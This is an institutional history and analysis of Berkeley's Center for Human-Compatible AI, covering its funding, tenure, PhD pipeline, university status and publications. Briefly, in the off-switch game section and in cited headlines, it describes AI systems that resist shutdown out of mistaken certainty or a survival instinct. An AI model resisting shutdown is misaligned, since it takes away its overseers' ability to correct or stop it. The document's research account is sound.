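# Why Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI Has Lasted: A Professor-Led Lab Compared with Interdisciplinary Institutes

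## The Berkeley center's first ten years and the claim about why it lasted

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how to keep artificial intelligence under human control. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, launched it in August 2016 and still directs it. PhD students do much of its research, and philanthropic donors supply most of its money. It held its tenth annual workshop in June 2026. In 2024, Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute, an older center with some of the same concerns. One explanation for the difference is that CHAI is an ordinary professor's lab inside a large technical department, whereas the Oxford institute employed contract researchers from several fields.

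Russell was a senior figure well before 2016. He earned a physics degree at Oxford in 1982 and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986, then joined the Berkeley faculty, where he has chaired the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS), according to his biography on CHAI's *Our People* page. He is best known in the field for the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports that more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it. By the time of the center's launch, he had also become an increasingly strong advocate for AI safety research, according to Conn's *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016).

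Russell criticizes engineers in his own field for giving AI systems a fixed objective and assuming that they have written it down correctly. At the launch, he gave the example of a household robot that cleans the bath with somebody's white dress because nobody told it that the dress matters more than the bath. Russell (2020), in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, calls this approach the standard model of AI and proposes a replacement in which the machine exists to help people get the future they prefer, is uncertain what they prefer, and treats their behavior as evidence.

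The machine has a reason to accept shutdown because it is uncertain what its user wants. Suppose it is considering an action that it thinks equally likely to be worth 10 points or −20 points to its user. Acting is worth −5 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and the user knows which case holds, the user will permit the good action and stop the bad one, for an average of 5. The machine therefore does best by letting the user decide whether to switch it off. Russell and three Berkeley colleagues published a general version of this argument in 2017 as "The Off-Switch Game". Russell concedes that a machine that wrongly believes it already knows its user's preferences can still resist shutdown. A decade on, in an interview with *TI pioneer*, from the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he was still arguing for AI that is never fully certain of its objective.

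Seven other professors joined Russell as co-principal investigators. A principal investigator is the researcher formally responsible for a grant and the group it funds. Three were at Berkeley: Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who work on robotics and machine learning, and Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at the University of Michigan. A notice from the week of the launch, TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016), gives the same list. All the founders already had faculty posts, so none of them needed the center for a job. The center gave them a common name and money, through CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) grant of about $5.6 million over five years from the Open Philanthropy Project.

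The Berkeley center and the interdisciplinary institutes differ mainly in who employs their people and for how long, and little in subject matter. Russell said at the launch that he expected to add economists, philosophers and other social scientists, and he did. CHAI's affiliates include the philosophers Niko Kolodny and Lara Buchak, the sociologist Marion Fourcade, the economist Demian Pouzo and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. But each of them has a professorship elsewhere and gives the center some time. An interdisciplinary institute, in this comparison, has mainly its own contract researchers, without a department's professorships or PhD program to support them.

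### What counts as lasting

A center persists as long as it keeps working under its own name, with researchers, money and output. This definition excludes three things that are often mistaken for persistence.

A center's website is weak evidence that the center is still active, because a name can stay on a page after the activity behind it has stopped. As late as January 2026, CHAI's *About* page still listed the Future of Humanity Institute as a partner, well over a year after Oxford had closed it. CHAI's own roster is also out of date, since the entry for the psychologist Tania Lombrozo lists her move to Princeton in July 2018 as a future event.

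Ideas can also outlive the institution that produced them. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in 2020, covers the risks of the standard model, the principles of the new one and, by Russell's account, most of the technical material in the center's papers up to then. If Berkeley closed the center, computer science students around the world would still read about assistance games (the formal setting in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it does not know). That influence would probably be worth more than another decade of workshops, but it would not mean that the center had lasted.

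Several people from the center now work elsewhere. Dan Hendrycks, a PhD student there until 2022, directs the Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit. Adam Gleave, who finished in 2023, founded the research organization FAR AI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the off-switch paper, teaches at MIT, and Rohin Shah works on safety at Google DeepMind. All four would continue their work even if the center closed. Likewise, Owain Evans, who used to work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want) at the Oxford institute, now leads his own research group in Berkeley and is a CHAI affiliate. His career reflects well on the institute, but it doesn't show that the institute lasted.

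How long a center lasts is therefore a narrow measure and does not show how good the center is. A center that closes after its people and ideas have spread may have done more good than one that stays open out of habit.

### The record from 2016 to 2026

Nearly all the evidence about the Berkeley center's size comes from the center itself. Russell and his staff wrote three public progress reports, in September 2020, April 2022 and May 2023. Because the center depends on gifts, it has a reason to show donors that it is growing. Its figures should therefore be read with some caution, although most of the details (papers, graduations, names) are easy to check.

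*CHAI 2022 Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) lists 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, roughly 25 PhD students and a staff of 5. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) lists only the year's additions and output, without totals. The sources for 2026 are the roster and CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). CHAI invited about 250 people to the workshop, at a conference center on the California coast.

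| Date | People | Output and events | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 8 founding investigators: 4 at Berkeley, 2 at Cornell, 2 at Michigan | Launch | TerraSwarm |
| September 2020 | 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliates, about 25 PhD students, 5 staff | First four years of papers | Russell, 2020 |
| June 2021 | | Fifth workshop, online, over 150 attendees | Russell, 2022 |
| April 2022 | Same totals as in 2020; 8 new graduate students and 8 new affiliates in 18 months | 54 papers and 6 PhDs finished in 18 months | Russell, 2022 |
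| May 2023 | 2 new graduate students, 3 new postdocs, 4 new affiliates in a year | 32 papers and 4 PhDs finished in a year | Russell, 2023 |
| June 2023 | | Seventh workshop, over 200 attendees | Russell, 2023 |
| June 2026 | | Tenth workshop, about 250 invited | CHAI |
| September 2026 | Roster: 10 faculty, 30 affiliates, 20 PhD students, 3 staff | | CHAI |

The 2022 totals are almost certainly two years old. The sentence that contains them is identical to one in the 2020 report, and the paragraph before it still introduces an account of the center's "first four years", although the center was by then well into its sixth. The same document records eight new affiliates since mid-2020, which is hard to reconcile with an unchanged total of 18. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a charity evaluator's profile, says the center was funding and training 25 to 30 PhD students in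 the 2020–21 academic year, which fits the earlier date. So the familiar figure of 25 students describes the center in 2020, and nobody seems to have published a new count in 2022.

The counts for each reporting period are more informative than the totals, though they also have problems. The six PhDs counted in the 2022 report seem to include Karthika Mohan, who left for a post at Oregon State University. She had been a postdoc, a researcher on a short appointment after the doctorate, and is listed as one a few pages later. Without her, the center graduated five students in 18 months and then four in the next reporting year, a steady rate of three to four a year. The paper counts cannot be read as a trend, because the 54 papers are by "CHAI researchers", the 32 are by "CHAI student researchers", and the two counts cover different lengths of time.

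Intake looks less steady, with eight new graduate students in one period and two in the next. A lab that graduates four students a year would shrink if it kept admitting only two. The roster gives some reason to doubt that intake stayed that low, because it lists four current students who began their PhDs in the autumn of 2022, within the year for which the 2023 report counted two. The most likely explanation is that students join the center after they arrive at Berkeley. Rohin Shah joined in his fourth year, after starting in another area of computer science. If that is common, a report written in May will undercount the year's entrants.

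There are no published headcounts or progress reports for the period after May 2023. The archive copy of CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) includes the site's current menu, which lists only one annual report, for May 2022 to May 2023. Later figures have to be counted from the roster. In early September 2026 it had 10 faculty, 30 affiliates, 3 staff, 6 researchers, 7 research fellows (mostly postdocs), 20 PhD students and 1 master's student. Two of the PhD students entered in 2019, five in 2020, three in 2021, four in 2022, two in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2025.

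The page evidently still lists some people who have left. It shows two students from the 2019 intake as present, which would put them in their eighth year, and Lombrozo's entry is eight years out of date. The number of current students is probably below twenty, unless the page also omits newcomers, which is possible because it lists only one student for 2025. The list does show that the center was still taking on PhD students nine years after its launch. It had also taken on new professors. Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, both assistant professors at Berkeley, appear among the faculty with most of the founders.

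The workshops are easier to track over time. The fifth was in 2021, the seventh in 2023 and the tenth in 2026, so the center has not skipped a year, even through the pandemic. The first two of these drew over 150 and over 200 people, and about 250 were invited to the third. These figures are a poor measure of the center's size because most guests come from elsewhere; participants in 2021 came from more than 100 institutions. Holding a workshop this large every year shows that the center has staff, some money and a reputation that people will travel for, but it doesn't show whether the research group is growing or shrinking.

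By the definition above, the Berkeley center has persisted. It has kept its name, has recent students and has held its workshops without a break. It still had a director in the autumn of 2026, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. It is unclear how active the center has been since 2023 compared with its early years, so "still going" is a safer description than "thriving".

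### The claim in four premises

The explanation that credits the center's form has a good deal of common sense behind it. Spelled out, it needs four premises.

1. The director's post does not depend on the center. Russell has tenure, a permanent academic appointment that a university can end only for narrow reasons. If every donor left, Berkeley would still employ him.
2. PhD students give the center a renewable workforce. New ones arrive most years, and they expect to leave after five or six, so the center never has to find them permanent jobs.
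3. A large technical department shelters the center and recognizes its work. EECS employs the Berkeley professors and admits most of the students, and it treats a paper on assistance games as ordinary computer science.
4. Institutes without these features fail for lack of them. Their researchers have fixed-term contracts, which end on a set date unless somebody renews them, and no department regards those researchers as its own.

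The premises about Berkeley seem plausible. CHAI calls itself a research lab and "part of UC Berkeley's world-class computer science department" on its home page. The Russell report of 2023 places it within the Berkeley AI Research Lab, a larger group of the university's AI professors. The center sought recognition from the start. Russell did not want the new model to stay inside what the 2020 report called a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community", so the center sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences, where any other Berkeley AI group also wants to publish.

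Yet all three could be true without explaining why the center has lasted. Tenure is the clearest case, because it guarantees Russell's job but not the center's survival. One could argue that it makes closure more likely, since a director who loses nothing when his center closes has less reason to fight for it than the head of an institute that runs on contract money. Tenure does prevent the center from closing because its leader had to leave when a grant ran out. But it also ties the center to Russell's career, and he finished his doctorate forty years ago. Labs of this kind usually end when the professor retires, and because Russell has been the only director, the ten-year record contains no evidence about whether this one can survive a change of leader.

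The staffing premise is also only partly accurate. Alongside 20 PhD students, the center's roster lists 13 researchers and research fellows, including a political scientist, a former journalist who works on recommender systems, and several postdocs. None of the 13 has a professorship or a place in a PhD program. To that extent, the Berkeley center contains a small institute of the kind that is fragile according to the argument. It would be useful to know whether the number of these posts varies with grants while the number of students stays steady.

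Another difficulty is that the features nearly always occur together, because the department grants the tenure, admits the students and hosts the lab. The first three premises therefore supply much less than three independent reasons. To find out which feature matters, we need centers that have some of them and lack the rest, such as an institute with a tenured director but no PhD students of its own.

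The argument depends mostly on its last premise, the only one about cause. Oxford's closure of the Future of Humanity Institute is consistent with that premise, but it is weak evidence, because the comparison has only one closure and one survivor, which differ in country, funders, leadership and university politics as well as in form. Supporting the premise would require examples of institutes that closed because they lacked a department's protection. On a strict reading, the premise also implies that no institute can last for decades on contract staff, so one clear counterexample would refute it. A weaker reading, that such institutes close more often, would allow for that counterexample, but two cases are too few to estimate closure rates.

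## How a tenured professor and PhD students keep a lab going

The first two premises are about ordinary employment, so the University of California's personnel rules and the careers of the center's students are a good test of them. Russell's job is as safe as the first premise claims, and the center has gained new researchers from among PhD students for a decade. However, tenure protects Russell and the department supports the students, so the center benefits only while they choose to work under its name.

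### Who pays the people in a professor's lab

In a typical American computer science department, the university pays the professor who runs a lab, grants pay the postdocs and research staff, and students are supported by some mix of grants, teaching jobs and fellowships. The end of a grant therefore affects each group differently.

The section on professors in the University of California's Academic Personnel Manual (*APM*, 2025), which covers all the university's campuses, requires the university to budget for a professorship before filling it. It also places professors in departments that both teach and do research, or in equivalent units such as colleges, unless the university's president approves an exception. A research center without a teaching program therefore cannot normally create its own professorship, and Russell's post belongs to EECS rather than to the center.

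Associate and full professors have tenure. Under the tenure section of the University of California's *APM* (2025), their appointments continue until they retire or the university demotes or dismisses them. To end an appointment, the university needs good cause and must first offer a hearing before a committee of the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty. It must also reserve the post's budget until the holder leaves. The Regents, the university's governing board, make the final decision on a dismissal, according to the Daily Bruin (2026), UCLA's student newspaper. A draft of the University of California's *University Policy on Faculty Conduct and the Administration of Discipline* mentions a separate procedure for professors who perform incompetently. Losing donors is neither misconduct nor incompetence, so Berkeley could not dismiss Russell just because the center ran out of money.

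A professor's title gives much less protection if the post has no permanent budget. In *Adelson v. Regents of University of California* (1982), a California Court of Appeal case, a faculty member contested the university's decision not to reappoint him. A hearing committee had found that his campus, by custom, did not remove long-serving associate and full professors in "soft money" posts (those that depend on outside grants) without adequate cause, but that this protection lasted only while the outside money continued.

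Assistant professors have partial job protection. The university appoints them for at most two years at a time and normally for no more than eight years in total, and it may consider its finances when deciding whether to renew them. The center's roster lists Emma Pierson and Serina Chang as assistant professors, so not all of Russell's possible successors have his job security.

Universities commonly employ professors for nine months of the year. American professors can usually pay themselves from their grants for the summer, at the same monthly rate. A professor who does this for all three months would lose a quarter of their income if every grant ended, but would keep the job.

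Professors can also apply for grants in their own names, whereas a postdoc usually needs special permission or a professor to act as principal investigator. Similarly, postdocs at the Berkeley center guide interns and could guide a PhD student's daily work, but a professor normally has to chair the dissertation committee. The center's professors often share this duty. Russell and Anca Dragan co-chaired the committee for Hadfield-Menell (2021), *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was the only chair for Gleave (2022), *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, and an ordinary committee member for Milli (2022), *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, whose chairs were Dragan and Moritz Hardt. Hardt has since become a director at a Max Planck institute in Germany. A student with two chairs can usually finish even if one of them moves away.

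Students apply to Berkeley's PhD programs because the center cannot admit anyone. On CHAI's roster, Pierson asks applicants to apply to the university and mention her name. Admitted students usually get support from a research assistantship on a professor's grants, a teaching job in the department or an outside fellowship. At least three of the twenty PhD students on the roster have won fellowships: Cassidy Laidlaw from a US defense program, Aly Lidayan from the Hertz Foundation and Karim Abdel Sadek from a fund for research on cooperative AI. These three could keep their awards if the center closed. Several others have a second adviser outside the center's faculty, such as Claire Tomlin or Sanjit Seshia, who could support them from a different grant.

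Postdocs and research scientists have the least protection, because the university can let their contracts run out. The Davis campus's rules define dismissal as ending an appointment for good cause before its end date (University of California, 2020), so letting a contract expire is not a dismissal. The university also has a policy for laying off academics outside the Academic Senate, which appears in a list of revised rules (University of California, 2022).

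### A year without grants

Suppose two research groups of ten people lose all outside funding for twelve months, after which it returns. The first is a lab with a tenured professor, six PhD students and three postdocs or research staff, roughly the same mix as the Berkeley center's roster. The second is an institute whose ten researchers, including its director, are all on fixed-term contracts. Neither group has savings, and every grant-funded contract ends on the day the money does.

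| Group | People at the start | Who pays them during the gap | Still employed or enrolled after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab like the Berkeley center | 1 tenured professor | The university, for nine months' work | 1 |
| Lab like the Berkeley center | 1 PhD student with a fellowship | An outside foundation | 1 |
| Lab like the Berkeley center | 5 PhD students who had been on grants | The department, for teaching | 5 |
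| Lab like the Berkeley center | 3 postdocs and research staff | Nobody | 0 |
| Hypothetical institute | 10 researchers on fixed-term contracts | Nobody | 0 |

At the end of the year, the lab still has seven of its ten people and the institute has none. The lab does lose research time. A teaching job takes around 20 hours a week, so five students who lose half their working time lose about two and a half years of research between them. But when the money returns, the professor is there to receive it, and may well have spent the gap applying for it. The institute would have to recruit everyone again, and after the first day it would have had nobody at the university who could apply for a new grant.

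These results depend heavily on the assumptions that the department has enough teaching jobs and that all the institute's contracts end at once. If the department could offer only three jobs, and the other two students left, the lab would end the year with five people. If the institute's contracts ran for three years, with end dates spread evenly, and the host university honored them from its own budget, only three or four would expire during the gap. The institute would then keep six or seven people, about as many as the lab. So in a single bad year, a host university that covers existing contracts can protect an institute's staffing roughly as well as tenure and teaching jobs protect a lab's.

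The difference grows if the gap is longer. With no renewals, the institute with staggered contracts would be empty after three years. A lab that admitted no new students would lose about one of its six a year to graduation, leaving the professor and three students after three years and only the tenured professor after six. The PhD program therefore gives a lab a few years to find new money.

The Berkeley center is also more than a lab. Besides its contract researchers, it has an executive director, an assistant director and an assistant to Russell. In a year without money, most of these people would have to leave or find other support, and the annual workshop would probably stop well before any student's thesis work did. Russell's research group is the part most likely to survive, and it could easily go on publishing without the center's name.

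The objection that tenure protects the professor and not the center has some force. Berkeley reviews its professors on teaching, research, professional activity and service. Running a center may count toward the last two, but a professor who closed one and continued to teach and publish would have little to fear from a review. When Russell retires, the budget reserved for his post will not pass to the center, and the university can fill the post with somebody who works on something else.

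The objection is right that tenure doesn't guarantee a center will last, but tenure does make a center much cheaper to keep open. Russell doesn't need to fund his own salary before raising money for other people's, and after a bad year he can start again without being rehired. The director of the hypothetical institute has to fund their own salary first, and must stop looking for money if their contract runs out before they find it. So the first premise explains why a professor-led center can recover after losing its funding, provided the professor still wants one.

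Tenure also doesn't stop professors from leaving. Tom Griffiths, one of the four Berkeley founders, is now at Princeton, though the center still lists him among its faculty. Rediet Abebe, an affiliate and former Berkeley assistant professor, is now at Tübingen. The center could continue without them because neither directed it, but other labs have closed when their only professor left.

### What the students produced and where they went

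The second premise depends on the students doing enough work to sustain a research center, and the paper counts in Russell's 2022 and 2023 reports suggest that they do. Some of their work is close to the center's original aim of building machines that learn what people want. Rohin Shah's thesis is about inferring people's preferences from the state of the world, since people have already arranged much of it to suit themselves. Micah Carroll, a current student, worked with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell on recommender systems that change what their users want and on how to penalize the systems for doing so.

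Other work is about how AI systems fail. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their co-authors, including Russell, trained a program to beat Go-playing AI stronger than any human player. The program won with a strategy so poor that, by Russell's account, no human would have fallen for it. The result supported the center's argument that impressive performance does not show that a system works as intended.

The students' work continued after the last progress report. The *Stuart Russell 0001* page on dblp, a computer-science publication database, lists a 2025 paper on the off-switch game for cases where the machine and the human do not see everything. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell wrote the original paper, and only Russell is among the new paper's six authors. His co-authors include Mark Bedaywi, who began his PhD in 2024; Andrew Garber, who came to the center as an intern after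 his first degree; and Scott Emmons, a former student there who now works at Google DeepMind. In eight years, the people working on the problem had changed almost completely, but the center was still publishing on it.

The table below, based on the roster and Russell's two reports, tracks 14 people who finished PhDs from 2020 onward. It leaves out Karthika Mohan because she had been a postdoc (CHAI, 2021). The 2023 report names four of the 14: Gleave, Michael Dennis, Paria Rashidinejad and Andrea Bajcsy.

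| Graduate | Finished | First job | Later job, if different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | 2020 | Google DeepMind | |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2021 | Assistant professor, MIT | |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2021 | Cruise, a self-driving car company | |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2021 | Postdoc, Cornell Tech | Head of Hortus AI |
| Vael Gates | 2021 | Postdoc, Stanford | FAR AI |
| Smitha Milli | 2022 | Postdoc | Meta |
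| Dan Hendrycks | 2022 | Center for AI Safety | |
| Adam Gleave | 2022–23 | FAR AI | |
| Michael Dennis | 2022–23 | Google DeepMind | |
| Andrea Bajcsy | 2022–23 | Professor, Carnegie Mellon | |
| Paria Rashidinejad | 2022–23 | Postdoc, Berkeley AI Research Lab | Research fellow at the center |
| Sam Toyer | 2024 | OpenAI | |
| Olivia Watkins | 2024 | OpenAI | |
| Scott Emmons | Not stated | Google DeepMind | |

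The count of four for 2022–23 is too low because it omits Milli, whose thesis is from the summer of 2022, within the period the report covers. The reports also don't cover January to April 2022. The center therefore probably produced more than the three to four graduates a year that its totals imply for those years.

Half of the 14 went on to technology companies, counting each person's latest known job: three to Google DeepMind, two to OpenAI, one to Meta and one to Cruise. Three work at organizations that specialize in AI safety, two are professors, one is still at Berkeley, and Gilbert runs Hortus AI. First jobs seem to be shifting away from universities. Six of the 11 who finished by the spring of 2023 went first to a university and none of the other three did, but three people are too few to establish a trend.

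PhD students always leave, and offers from AI companies mainly affect where they go. The center loses some of its best students to these companies just as they become most useful, as does any successful lab in the field, but this affects how long the center lasts less than one might expect. A good record of jobs may even attract applicants. Some former students also continue the center's kind of work elsewhere, including Shah, who joined DeepMind's technical safety team, and Toyer, who is on OpenAI's model safety team.

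Losing students to companies is a bigger problem when they have not finished their PhDs. Lawrence Chan began working at METR, which evaluates AI models, in January 2023, and his roster entry describes him as still pursuing his PhD. Daniel Filan is listed among the alumni as a research manager at the training program MATS, although his entry also describes him as a PhD student. Companies may also hire people before they apply for a PhD, and the center's records do not include those people.

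### How turnover renews a lab and drains it

The roster gives start and end dates for 13 former PhD students, who took about five and a half years on average. This is a normal length; *Celebrating Computer Sciences' PhD students* (Robey, 2025) gives an average of five to seven years for the computer science department at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The six former contract staff with dates on the roster, including postdocs and engineers, stayed just over two years on average. Some of the students joined the center partway through their degrees, so the true difference is smaller, but PhD students still seem to be the more stable part of the workforce, even though everybody expects them to leave.

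The center needs new PhD students each year to stay the same size. The number of students in a stable group equals the number who arrive each year multiplied by the years each one stays. If each student stays five and a half years, a lab of 20 needs between three and four new students a year, and a lab of 25 needs between four and five.

The center has ways of finding PhD students that a new group would lack. It has run internships since 2017, and three of the current students, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li, were interns before they began their PhDs. Another, Julian Yocum, came to Berkeley from MIT, where his adviser had been Hadfield-Menell, a graduate of the center. Older students also train newer recruits. Toyer, Emmons, Rachel Freedman and Niklas Lauffer supervised interns, and CHAI's *Spotlights* describes weekly research meetings for the graduate students.

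Students are usually most productive in the last two years of a PhD, when they know the literature and can supervise others, and then they leave. Their software and half-finished projects often lose their main maintainer. Contract researchers could provide continuity, but both of the center's research engineers left in 2021, Cody Wild for Google and Steven Wang for a master's degree in Zurich. Russell stays, and every year he has to explain the same ideas to new people and decide which unfinished work someone else should take on.

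PhD students' career needs also affect what the center can study. Students need papers accepted at major conferences, preferably several before they graduate, which favors projects that produce a clear result in about a year over a difficult theory that might fail after five. Students also have their own interests. Shah spent his first years at Berkeley studying how to generate programs automatically. Hendrycks led the creation of a test of knowledge in many subjects that became a standard measure of how capable language models are, but it has little to do with machines that are uncertain about their users' wishes.

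Russell wanted the center's work to compete in mainstream AI, so academic incentives often favor the research direction he chose. The center has also published work that academia rewards poorly, such as a software library for imitation learning (training a machine to copy demonstrations). But nobody can order a PhD student to complete a ten-year research program, whereas an institute can assign its employees to one, at least until their contracts end. PhD students make a lab durable partly because they are free to do what their field rewards, but that freedom also makes it harder for the lab to stay on one problem.

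### Did fewer students join after 2021?

The number of new graduate students fell from eight in the first progress report to two in the second, which looks like a collapse in recruitment. The first report covered a longer period, but even after adjusting for that, the drop is more than 60%.

It is better to compare the number of new PhD students per autumn, because nearly all of them start then. The first period contains two autumns and the second only one, so the average fell from four per autumn to two. This could easily be chance. If each of the ten students had been equally likely to arrive in any of the three autumns, the last autumn would have received two or fewer about 30% of the time. The center also hired three postdocs in the second period, up from one in the first, so the number of new junior researchers per year fell only from six to five.

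The count of two was also probably too low, since the roster lists four students from that autumn. It lists eight from 2020 and 2021, which matches the earlier report, so its dates show no fall in recruitment by 2022.

The evidence weakly favors a modest decline in new students after 2022. The roster lists 12 students who started in the three autumns from 2020 to 2022, but only six who started in the three from 2023 to 2025. If the rate had been constant, a split at least this lopsided toward the earlier years would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The recent count may also be too low because some students join late or the page is outdated. But a few students from the earlier years may already have left the list, which would make the real decline larger.

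If the decline is real, it will take years to show in the center's size. Seven of the 20 students on the roster began in 2019 or 2020, so by September 2026 they had been at Berkeley for at least six years. Some have probably finished already, and if all seven have, the center has about 13 students. With two new students a year, it would eventually settle at around 11, half as many as with four a year. Eleven students could still keep the center going, but each departure would be harder to replace, and a larger share of the work would depend on researchers whose contracts end with their grants.

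## What the computer-science department supplies

The third premise is that the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS) shelters the center and treats its research as ordinary computer science. "Shelter" could mean services, such as admissions, payroll and office space. It could mean recognition, where the department and the wider field judge the center's work by their usual standards. Or it could mean protection, where colleagues have a stake in the center and would defend it. A department could easily provide one without the others. How much protection the center needs depends on who could close it, which depends on what kind of organization it is.

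### The center's formal status

CHAI's home page places the center in the computer science department, while *Work With Us*, its page for job applicants, places it in the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR). The *About* page describes a "multi-institution research group", and Russell's 2022 report mentions branches at Michigan and Cornell. The Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society (CITRIS), an interdisciplinary institute headquartered on the Berkeley campus, is one of the center's sponsors. A CITRIS news item about Anca Dragan counts her among the institute's own researchers and puts the center "at CITRIS".

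These descriptions can all be true, because a professor can belong to a department, a lab and an institute at once. But the university treats different kinds of research body differently. *Research Units*, the University of California's systemwide policy, defines an organized research unit (ORU) as an academic unit that the university sets up to support research across departments. A laboratory whose professors nearly all come from one department is a departmental laboratory, not an ORU. In a looser category, the "non-ORU center", a group can call itself a center if the chancellor, who heads the campus, approves after consulting the Academic Senate.

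The Berkeley center is very probably not an organized research unit (ORU). UC Berkeley's *Vice Chancellor for Research* (2025), an organization chart, lists 33 research units besides the museums and field stations. They include CITRIS and the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, but not CHAI or BAIR. The chart does not use the term ORU, and some units might report to a dean instead, so this evidence is good but not conclusive.

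The center's membership looks like that of a departmental laboratory. Two psychologists on its faculty list, Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo, were at Berkeley but have moved to Princeton. The five people on the list who still work at Berkeley all have posts in EECS, although Serina Chang shares hers with a program in computational health. The branches at Cornell and Michigan don't make the center a multicampus unit, because the university's category for such units covers only its own campuses and the national laboratories.

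The name suggests a non-ORU center, since a group that isn't an ORU needs the chancellor's approval to call itself a "center". There seems to be no public record of whether Berkeley gave that approval in 2016 or what conditions it set.

### Who could close it

Organized research units (ORUs) have the most demanding rules. The University of California's *Regents Policy 2307* (1993) requires a tenured professor to head each one unless the university's president authorizes another arrangement. An ORU must involve at least two departments, and its research aims cannot be essentially the same as those of an existing department. It has no budgeted faculty posts and cannot award professorial titles. The university cannot continue an ORU without periodic review.

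The campuses work out the details. Under UC Santa Cruz's *Organized Research Unit (ORU) Procedures*, a committee reviews each ORU at least every five years to check that its research is of high quality and that the campus is spending its resources sensibly. After a review, the campus can recommend closure to the chancellor. At a "sunset review" after fifteen years, and at every later review, the unit has to justify its existence on its scholarly merit and the campus's priorities. The Regents' policy gives the final decision on closing an ORU to the university's president, but the systemwide rules leave it to the campus, so the president has presumably delegated it.

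No single procedure governs non-ORU centers. A campus that approves one can set conditions such as regular reviews, an advisory committee, progress reports and an official to whom the director reports. UC Santa Barbara requires a review of such centers every five years, after which the official who established the center can close it. The official doesn't have to consult the Academic Senate about the closure if the Senate had no part in setting the center up. Berkeley's procedure may differ.

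| If the Berkeley center is | Reviews | Who could formally close it |
|---|---|---|
| A departmental laboratory | None under the rules on research units | Nobody needs to: it ends when its professors stop running it |
| A non-ORU center | Whatever Berkeley required when it approved the center | Probably the official who approved it, if Berkeley follows the same practice as Santa Barbara |
| An ORU | Every five years or less, with a sunset review after fifteen | The chancellor, after a campus review |

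Becoming an ORU would therefore not obviously have made the center safer. An ORU that opened in 2016 on Santa Cruz's schedule would have had reviews by 2021 and 2026, and would face its sunset review in 2031. The rule for multicampus units is even stricter: they lapse at the end of each five-year term unless they request a review and an extension. ORU status has advantages, including a possible university budget, but administrators have fewer occasions to decide whether a looser body should continue.

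If Berkeley withdrew its approval, it could take away the center's name and perhaps its office, but the professors and students would stay. The university would save little money, since the center runs mainly on gifts. That weakens the motive for closing it, but the same is true of any institute that runs on outside money, so low cost alone cannot explain why this center has lasted.

### Admissions, payroll and office space

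Admissions is the one service the center could not easily get without a department. A UC Berkeley staff list shows that EECS has its own graduate advisers, admissions officers and contact address for PhD funding. CHAI does none of this work and discusses supervision with applicants only after they are admitted. The department therefore recruits and selects the center's students, at almost no cost to the center.

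The center's research fellows, mostly postdocs, receive two years of funding, renewable for a third, with salaries based on Berkeley's scales and help with visas. Any institute on campus could offer these terms, because they come from the university rather than from EECS. Some of the center's administrative support comes from outside the university. According to CHAI's roster, Russell's assistant works for a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

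There is little evidence that EECS houses the center. CHAI's website lists an office in the Bakar Gateway building on Hearst Avenue, while the department's graduate advisers work in Soda Hall and Cory Hall. Students and professors may well have desks in the department, but they would have them even without the center.

The university's rules also make it hard for any research institute to do without departments. An ORU has no professorships of its own and needs the president's permission to teach courses for credit. An interdisciplinary institute at Berkeley therefore has to borrow professors from departments, and it can reach PhD students only through a degree program. If depending on a department helps a center last, all of Berkeley's institutes should benefit. Part of the Berkeley center's apparent advantage may then come from its university rather than its form, which makes the comparison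 with Oxford harder to interpret.

### Publishing in the mainstream

The center aims most of its papers at selective mainstream conferences because, in Russell's view, a safe way to build machines is useless if nobody adopts it. Computer scientists publish their most important work at conferences, where reviewers from the field reject most submissions. Russell's 2022 report names NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences, along with others on AI in general, reasoning under uncertainty, and how people interact with robots.

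When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the center in 2016, it expected a well-funded center at a major university to give safety research a firmer place within machine learning. It also regarded Russell as more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of.

The strategy got papers accepted. For the 18 months from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, Russell's report lists 54 papers, of which 25 were at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, excluding workshops. The table below sorts those 25 roughly by topic, based mostly on their titles. The first group covers learning what people want, helping them, or avoiding harmful behavior by machines.

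| Conference | Preferences, assistance and safety | Learning by imitation | Other topics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| ICLR 2021 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| ICML 2021 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 3 | 11 | 25 |

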